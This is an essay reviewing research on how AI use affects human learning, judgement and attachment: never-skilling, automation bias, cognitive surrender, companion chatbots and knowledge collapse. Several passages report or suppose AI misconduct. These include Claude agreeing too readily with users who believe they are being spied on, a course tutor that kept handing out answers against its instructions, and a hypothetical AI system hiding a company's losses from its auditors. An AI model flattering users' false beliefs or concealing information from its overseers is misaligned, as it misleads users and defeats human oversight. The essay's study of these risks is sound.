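A surgeon who trained after robots had taken over an operation has no old skill to recover if she ever has to do it by hand. This is never-skilling, in which a person doesn't learn a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it.

The term comes from medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits it to the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, who listed it with deskilling and "mis-skilling", or learning to do something badly by picking up an AI system's mistakes. *AI In Dental Education* reports that Ke and colleagues applied the term to basic clinical reasoning in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article.

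*Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper that applies lessons from aviation to medicine, treats never-skilling as a more fundamental concern than deskilling for doctors who train with AI. One reason is that these doctors would have trouble noticing it. A pilot whose landings get rougher can remember smoother ones, but a doctor who has always read scans with AI has no earlier performance to compare with her current one. Never-skilling also matters more to Russell's argument. People whose skills have slipped can still teach some of what they remember until they retire, but what a civilisation knows in fifty years depends on what its young people learn.

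There is still no direct causal evidence that this is happening to young doctors, so Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes it as a risk model and a research agenda. The existing experiments tested school pupils, university students, programmers and people recruited online.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

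The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The first group had only their textbook and notes. The second also had a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had the same model, but the researchers had given it the correct solution, the mistakes pupils commonly make, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer.

On the practice problems, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and those with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the guided-tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

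The percentages make the harm sound larger than it was. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils without AI averaged only 32 out of 100 on the exam, and that practising with the plain chatbot lowered scores by about 5 points. That is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, and it is useful for comparing experiments that used different tests.

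The plain chatbot does not seem to have harmed pupils by teaching them its mistakes, though it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" Its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not noticeably lower pupils' scores on the matching exam question. Its arithmetic errors, which pupils should have caught easily, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils were copying answers. If so, a more accurate chatbot would have raised their practice scores without teaching them any more mathematics.

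The pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. The school also gave pupils a reason to copy, because practice scores counted towards their final grades.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Adults who write software for a living also learned less when they had AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, describe the Anthropic experiment that Lenharo mentioned. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

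The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 17 per cent lower. They were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think working through those errors taught the first group how Trio behaves. This is a concern for employers who expect people to supervise AI-written code, because finding faults is the part of the job people would still do.

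From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
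| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the most curious or able programmers may have ended up in the lower half of the table. Still, the best scores came from two people who let the AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. The scores seem to have depended on the effort to understand the code, not on who produced it.

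In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. They earned a flat fee whether or not they learned anything.

### Giving up sooner

People also learn little from a hard problem unless they keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief AI use makes people quicker to give up in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant in a sidebar that had access to every answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping one meant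 choosing not to try.

The table gives the results for the last three problems, after the researchers had excluded people who failed basic checks.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
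| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, so it is the better guide to the effect on arithmetic. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems, although the reading experiment found both.

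Most people with AI in the second experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group, who never had AI. This doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful, because people who ask for hints may differ from those who ask for answers. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, far more than the comparison group, although both groups had worked without AI. The most likely explanation is that people who decline help differ from people who accept it.

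Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing AI finish a problem in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. People may also just have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. In the later experiments, the researchers took a sidebar away from the comparison group too, but it had contained only old solutions or general tips, so losing it would not have annoyed people much. They tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

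### The essay-writing study

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab drew far more attention in 2025 with "Your Brain on ChatGPT". They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions, 18 of them with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tool. They recorded the electrical activity of the writers' brains through sensors on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises the results: the ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. These effects persisted when some of the ChatGPT group wrote without help in a fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

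Only 18 people took part in that fourth session, which compared two groups who had swapped conditions. In their comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on brain activity without explaining clearly how they chose them or corrected for their number. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections did not necessarily have a less active brain. Even a real drop in connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

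The behavioural results are easier to interpret, but they show less than the phrase "cognitive debt" implies. People who had ChatGPT write a sentence will naturally struggle to quote it and feel that it isn't their own. Stanković and colleagues note that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used nothing, which doesn't fit the idea that every tool adds to the debt. They also found that the original paper gives opposite accounts of one quotation result from the fourth session. The study justifies running a larger one, but the headlines about damaged brains claimed much more than it showed.

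### People who learned more with AI

Customer service workers seem to have learned from AI while it helped them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions for a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could use or ignore. With it, they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The most experienced worked slightly faster but, according to Brynjolfsson, the quality of their work declined slightly.

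The software sometimes failed without warning, which let the researchers see how people worked without it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the study, reports that workers remained more productive during these outages than they had been before the company introduced AI. Those who had used the software longest and followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. Ordinary practice would also make new workers faster, but it doesn't easily explain why those who followed the AI closely kept larger gains, unless they were also the most motivated workers.

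Other evidence from workplaces is mixed. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer-service staff on Alibaba's shopping platform, customers' ratings rose most for the workers who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The researchers left long-term learning to future studies. Autor and colleagues found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. This is the opposite of what the call-centre results would suggest. It is also more worrying for never-skilling, because juniors still have to learn the job.

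In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT, without a teacher's instructions restricting it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

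About 61 per cent of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things. Only 9 per cent, probably fewer than ten people, mainly had it do the work for them. Their first essays got higher marks than those of students without AI, but the advantage had gone a week later, when they had to write unaided.

The largest trial so far also found a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish experiment. The team helped lecturers design AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to get them immediately or a term later. Some lecturers built coaches that asked questions. Others had students interview simulated managers or clients, or practise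 on unlimited exam problems.

Students in classes with these tools gained 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. That would move an average student ahead of about 63 per cent of the class, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. The trial could not show which tools worked, and most of the courses were in applied mathematics, statistics or similar subjects. Some tools also did not work as intended. One lecturer repeatedly rewrote his instructions because the AI "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

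Smaller studies of tutoring agree with this. In an experiment with 274 people, Pardos and Bhandari (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 2024) found no significant difference in learning between mathematics hints written by ChatGPT and by human tutors, though only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than people who had no hints. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. "Equivalent" meant a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a generous margin, since the harm in the Turkish school was smaller than that.

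### Why the results differ

How much people learn with AI depends a good deal on whether it completes the task for them, as an answer-giving chatbot does, or is meant to get them to complete it, as a tutoring system is. Pupils in Turkey learned less when they could ask for the solution, and the harm disappeared when the same model gave only hints. Most of the lecturers in the university trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. Even with ordinary ChatGPT, the undergraduates who asked for explanations kept an advantage, while the few who had it write for them did not.

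The call-centre workers are an exception, because those who copied the AI most closely seem to have learned the most. One possible reason is what educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, guidance helps learners who have no mental framework for a problem but can get in the way once they have one. A new worker who doesn't know how to calm an angry customer may learn a lot from seeing a good reply and using it. The effect doesn't easily explain why AI would help senior patent lawyers and not junior ones, unless junior lawyers cannot yet tell what makes a draft good.

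The workers also got feedback from customers, who replied within moments, so they could see whether a suggestion had worked. They would soon face the same problem again. The programmers who fixed their own errors got harsher feedback when their code would not run. The pupils who copied answers got very little, because they couldn't tell from the chatbot's correct answer whether they could have found it themselves.

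People also learned more when they had a reason to. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them partly for their performance. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible. The Turkish pupils earned marks for completed practice problems, so their rewards partly worked against learning. These experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied the incentive alone, but the pattern fits the idea that people use AI to get whatever they are rewarded for.

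Study time is another difference. Contractor and Reyes distinguish how long students study from how much they learn per minute. Their experiment tested only the second, because students who finished early couldn't use the spare time for anything else. At home, a student can finish in five minutes and go out. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exercises that students did over ten years with software that adjusts problems to each learner. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes in those years may have contributed, but it covers ordinary study better than any of the trials.

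Pupils can also get around guided tutors. In the Turkish school, those with the hint-giving tutor could not open anything else on their laptops, and a teacher and a technician watched to make sure. A pupil at home who gets a hint can open another chatbot and ask for the answer. The trials show that AI can teach well, but not how many people will choose to use it that way.

### From one semester to a lifetime

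Liu and colleagues measured the effects of about ten minutes with AI, and Shen and Tamkin measured the effects of about half an hour. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before measuring. The university trial followed most classes for a single term. None of these studies showed never-skilling in the full sense, because everyone who failed to learn something could still have learned it later.

Researchers also cannot estimate the long-term loss by multiplying a small loss in one session by the number of days in a childhood. The losses might grow, as Liu and colleagues fear, because a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. They might also fade as exams approach, or as pupils learn that copying does not help them. Schools may adapt too. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), they adapted to calculators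 by protecting basic skills and moving on to harder reasoning, though AI can do some of that reasoning as well.

To find out, researchers would have to follow people through years of training, some with AI and some without, and then test them all without it. This is getting harder because hardly any students now avoid AI. Even in the university trial, students in the comparison classes could presumably use a chatbot at home, so the trial compared well-designed AI with whatever they were already doing. The technology also changes faster than a cohort can graduate. The Turkish pupils, for example, used a model that got half the answers wrong. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that do whole programming tasks than with the chat assistant in their study.

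A longer trial would still not test the most relevant part of Russell's argument. He expects people to stop learning because they will no longer need to, but the students in these trials had exams to pass and the call-centre workers had customers waiting. The jobs in which beginners learn may also disappear. The good results show that people can learn a great deal from AI when they have a reason to, but no experiment has tested what they would learn if they expected never to need the skill.

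## Handing over judgement

The pupils and programmers who learned less with AI ended up without a skill. Other people keep their skills but stop deciding things for themselves. A woman who writes perfectly well may ask a chatbot what to text her boyfriend, send its answer word for word and come back for the next one. She has lost some agency, which a writing test would not detect. A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but still decides where the boat goes. Russell's second premise covers both kinds of loss, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

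### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it did not report and followed its wrong instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

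A chatbot offers an answer, with reasons, to almost any question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts such an answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for a sum after working out for oneself which sum to do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why calculators and search engines did less harm to students' knowledge than generative AI seems to do.

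Shaw and Nave ran the reasoning test that Freire and colleagues described, which has seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. About a third had no AI, and the rest could open ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation. Those with access opened it for slightly more than half the puzzles, and followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

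The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the harm, because people without AI solved fewer than half the puzzles and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The share of puzzles solved is a better measure. The AI columns in this table include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot.

| Puzzles solved | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
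| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but the time limit had no clear effect on how well they told good advice from bad.

In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without these incentives. So people can be more careful when they have a reason to be and can see their mistakes. Even so, the group with incentives accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and did much worse on those puzzles than on a puzzle they had to solve without AI.

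Access to AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

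These experiments measured how people treat a familiar product that researchers have secretly sabotaged. Trusting ChatGPT with short puzzles is reasonable, because it usually gets them right. The stakes were low and each person took part only once, so the results can't show whether deferring to AI becomes a habit.

### What people ask Claude to decide

Real conversations are better evidence of what people hand over when something matters to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the theory of gradual disempowerment.

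They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into ranking economic growth above conservation, or write a public comment for him that misstates his view. By this definition, neither losing a skill nor taking advice is disempowering in itself.

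The researchers usually could not see what a person valued or what they did after the conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

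Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. They made up less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of use.

Only some of this is overuse. Distorted beliefs arose mostly from a fault in the system. Claude agreed too readily when people suspected, for instance, that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. The cases in which people acted against their own values are closer to Russell's worry. These people repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or an employer, and seem to have used Claude's wording unchanged. Some later regretted it and felt that the message had not really come from them. The researchers found signs of such actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that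 people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were lower than average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but higher than average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction would therefore miss much of the problem.

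Such a company might also make the problem worse, since developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

Claude itself did the classifying, which limits how reliable the numbers are. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a rater who confused "moderate" with "severe" would still count as agreeing. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the figure for distorted beliefs.

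Other errors would make the rates too low. A first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted. The classifier also assessed each conversation separately, so it could not detect someone who handed over fifty small decisions a week in separate conversations. The rate for software is low partly because the scale defines help with technical tasks as harmless to a person's control over his actions, so a programmer who let Claude make every design decision might not be counted.

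### A survey of 319 workers

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 programmers and other professionals who used AI at work at least once a week (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). The respondents gave 936 usable examples of what they had done with AI, and said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of them. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves. For every kind of thinking in the survey, from recalling facts to judging quality, respondents mostly said that AI had reduced the effort.

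Self-reported effort is weak evidence of how well people thought. Respondents had to remember a task and compare it with how they imagined doing it without AI. Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused an easier task with less critical thinking, often when they were pleased with the result. An editor who reads a draft closely and finds nothing to change may also report little effort.

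The survey also does not show what explains the link with confidence. Trusting AI may make people careless, but people may also trust it most with tasks that need little care, such as correcting grammar.

The respondents' reasons for not thinking harder are more informative. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who said he had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job. Eleven said that checking was not part of their work. These people's jobs leave little room for judgement, so they have not lost it or even chosen to give it up. Others still exercised judgement, but shifted more of their effort to checking facts, adapting the AI's text and steering the AI towards what they wanted.

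### Attachment to chatbots

People may also lose the will to manage without AI because they grow fond of it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, ran the main randomised study of emotional dependence on chatbots, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured dependence with a questionnaire about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it.

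Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study more dependent and lonelier, and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so people could have talked longer because they were becoming lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, the two research questions the team registered in advance were about voice and topic, not time.

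The results for voice and topic are less alarming. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice became less dependent than those who typed, though heavy use weakened the advantages of voice. People assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose freely, which is the opposite of what one would expect if confiding in a chatbot made people need it.

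In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a more likely cause, a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship. They adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm, humorous and ready to talk about supposed feelings. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

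People who used the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. They also found these versions more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between wanting and liking, which researchers also see in addiction. They found no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health. The effect on sadness is small, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access and dependence ought to be easiest to detect.

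Ordinary use of a companion may do little harm in the short run. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks were no lonelier than people who played word games, and after one and two weeks they reported more desire to connect with others. We can learn little from these trials about people who spend hours a day with a companion for years. Some of Kirk and colleagues' participants might have been at risk of such heavy use, since 4 per cent already used AI daily for company or emotional support before the trial began.

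### When deferring makes sense

A patient who follows her doctor's advice has not given up her agency, because she used it to choose the doctor. Someone who defers to an AI system may be acting just as sensibly if she has good reason to think it knows better than she does. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Their own figures make the case for deferring stronger than they do. People in the first experiment rejected 7.3 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2 per cent of its wrong ones. Suppose they did the same with a chatbot that was right 95 times out of 100. They would throw away about seven right answers and catch one wrong one, so they would finish with at most 89 right. Somebody who accepted every answer unread would get 95. In general, second-guessing an adviser helps only if

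share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected > share of advice that is right × share of right advice rejected

For people in the first experiment, this holds only when the chatbot is right less than about 73 per cent of the time. With the bonus and feedback of the third experiment, the threshold rises to about 84 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrative, because people would probably reject fewer answers from a better chatbot. But they suggest that as AI improves, conscientious people will have good reasons to stop relying on their own judgement.

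Deferring remains an exercise of agency only if the person can tell when to stop. The patient can change doctors if her treatment fails or a second doctor disagrees. To do that, she needs some sign that the advice is bad and somewhere else to go.

People do notice some signs of bad advice. In the third puzzle experiment, feedback helped participants reject more wrong answers and accept slightly more right ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people mostly rejected an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. But a capable system can presumably give plausible reasons for bad advice too.

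Many personal decisions provide no such feedback. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to Sharma and colleagues, that study found no discernible lasting benefit to their well-being. This undermines the claim that the chatbot was a better adviser, at least on those matters. No participant could have discovered the lack of benefit from her own case, because she could not know how things would have turned out had she ignored the advice.

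Deference therefore passes the test best when mistakes soon become obvious. A driver whose navigation app sends him into a field knows to stop following it, but someone whose chatbot has persuaded him that his sister is manipulative may see her less often, and so have fewer chances to find out that the chatbot was wrong. Some people would object to handing over such judgements even to a perfect adviser because they value autonomy itself, an objection that falls under Russell's fifth premise.

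### Checking what one cannot do

In the opinion essay *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, Evan Liu (2026) treats cognitive surrender as the real danger and rogue machines as a distraction. The two dangers are connected, because people who stop judging an AI system's work are less likely to notice when the system goes wrong.

Fifty-eight of the workers in Lee and colleagues' survey mentioned difficulty inspecting AI output, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether an answer was right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people who let AI do their thinking lose skill and motivation, which makes them worse at judging how far to trust it. They may then rely on it even where they shouldn't.

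People can sometimes check a task they can't do themselves. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that every row contains the numbers from 1 to 9. In the survey, 114 workers described comparing AI output with outside sources, and some checks of this kind need little expertise. Faults that don't show in the result are harder to catch. A passenger can't tell from landing in the right city whether anyone inspected the plane's wings.

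Software often has hidden faults of this kind. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes teams that accept AI-written code and gradually lose their shared understanding of how their own system works. The paper suggests they don't notice because using AI makes people overconfident, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The participants in those experiments weren't running software systems, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess about teams.

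A criminal can exploit such a team by hiding a flaw in code that nobody will read closely. Habitual deference also makes misuse easier in private life. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that people will defer "blindly" to assistants that seem much cleverer than they are, which would give whoever controls an assistant great influence over its users. For example, a lender could pay for an assistant to recommend its loans, and a customer who no longer compares interest rates would not notice.

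Handing over judgement can also make loss of control harder to prevent. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep reported losses low, and the system begins to hide them. An accountant who still knows how to audit the books might catch this in the first month. One who has only forwarded the system's reports for ten years would be as out of practice as Bainbridge's operators, and would probably miss it. The company would then not know that it needed to stop the system, even though it still could.

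The company could also use a second AI system to check the first, which would help if the two had different weaknesses. But Ibrahim and colleagues warn that many organisations may use the same systems and share the same flaws. And if the two systems disagreed about the accounts, someone would still have to work out which was right.

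## Whether a whole society can lose its knowledge

A company whose accountant has forgotten how to audit can hire another, as long as somebody is still training accountants. Russell's third premise is that eventually too few people would be learning such skills to pass them on.

### A trillion person-years

Russell argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that written knowledge can't keep a civilisation running unless people learn it, so every generation has to learn it again. He estimated the total time people have spent on this from the number who have ever lived and a guess at how long each spent learning what their civilisation needed.

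100 billion people × 10 years = 1 trillion person-years

The first number is sound: the Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born. The ten years is a much rougher estimate, because for most of history many children died before they could learn much, while those who survived went on learning in fields and workshops for decades. But Russell only wants to convey the scale, which an error of a factor of two or three would not change.

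Most of the trillion person-years in Russell's total went into learning the same things over again, such as how to plant grain or set a bone. The total therefore measures the effort of passing knowledge on, not the effort needed to replace it. If one generation failed to learn, the next would not have to repeat all of history, provided that books, machines or a few experts survived. Teaching all eight billion people alive today for ten years each would take 80 billion person-years, less than a tenth of Russell's total.

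### Chess after Deep Blue

Russell also thinks people spent those years learning because somebody had to do the work, and that they will stop when nobody has to. But people also learn for status, for pleasure and out of duty. Carpenters in Japan rebuild the Ise shrine every twenty years, although the old one is still standing, and each rebuilding trains the carpenters who will lead a later one.

Chess is a good test because machines have long been better at it than people. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people have not been needed to find good moves since. They still play, though. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million members in December 2022, and serious players train with programs that could beat any of them.

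AI programs seem to have made people better at the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They reported in 2023 that the quality of play had improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and that players were trying more moves nobody had played before. Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, was one exception. He retired three years later and described AI as an entity that could not be defeated.

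So people do not learn only what is useful, and Russell's claim is too strong as stated. But chess is fun, a game gives a clear result within hours, and spectators would rather watch people than programs. Sewage treatment has none of these attractions. Russell could still make the weaker claim that people freed from necessity will go on learning, but not necessarily what their civilisation runs on.

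The number of learners matters too. Preserving medical knowledge takes far fewer people than treating every patient. A few thousand enthusiasts might be enough to teach the next few thousand, as they are in chess, but they could not staff the hospitals if the machines stopped working.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge could also decline while people still had good reasons to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which nobody is lazy or short-sighted about their own interests. Everyone who takes AI advice gains from it, and people who come later bear the loss.

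To make a decision, each person in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, applies to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, applies to the case at hand. The two are complements, so each is worth more when the other is good. In the main version of the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom but understands no diseases cannot treat anyone.

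Let X be the precision of a society's general knowledge and Y the precision of one person's context-specific knowledge. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means smaller errors.) P(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X comes close enough to the truth to be useful, and P(Y) is the same for Y. In slightly simplified notation, a person can expect

Payoff = g × P(X) + c × P(X) × P(Y) − cost of effort

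Here g is the value of general knowledge on its own and c is the extra value of having both kinds. Since P(X) appears in both terms, good personal advice is worthless to people who have lost their general knowledge.

People improve their context-specific knowledge by making an effort, or by taking AI advice with accuracy A.

Y = what they knew already + k × effort + A

The number k converts effort into precision. Advice and effort both add to total precision, and each further gain in precision is worth less than the one before. Someone with excellent advice therefore gains little from studying her own case, and she sensibly studies it less.

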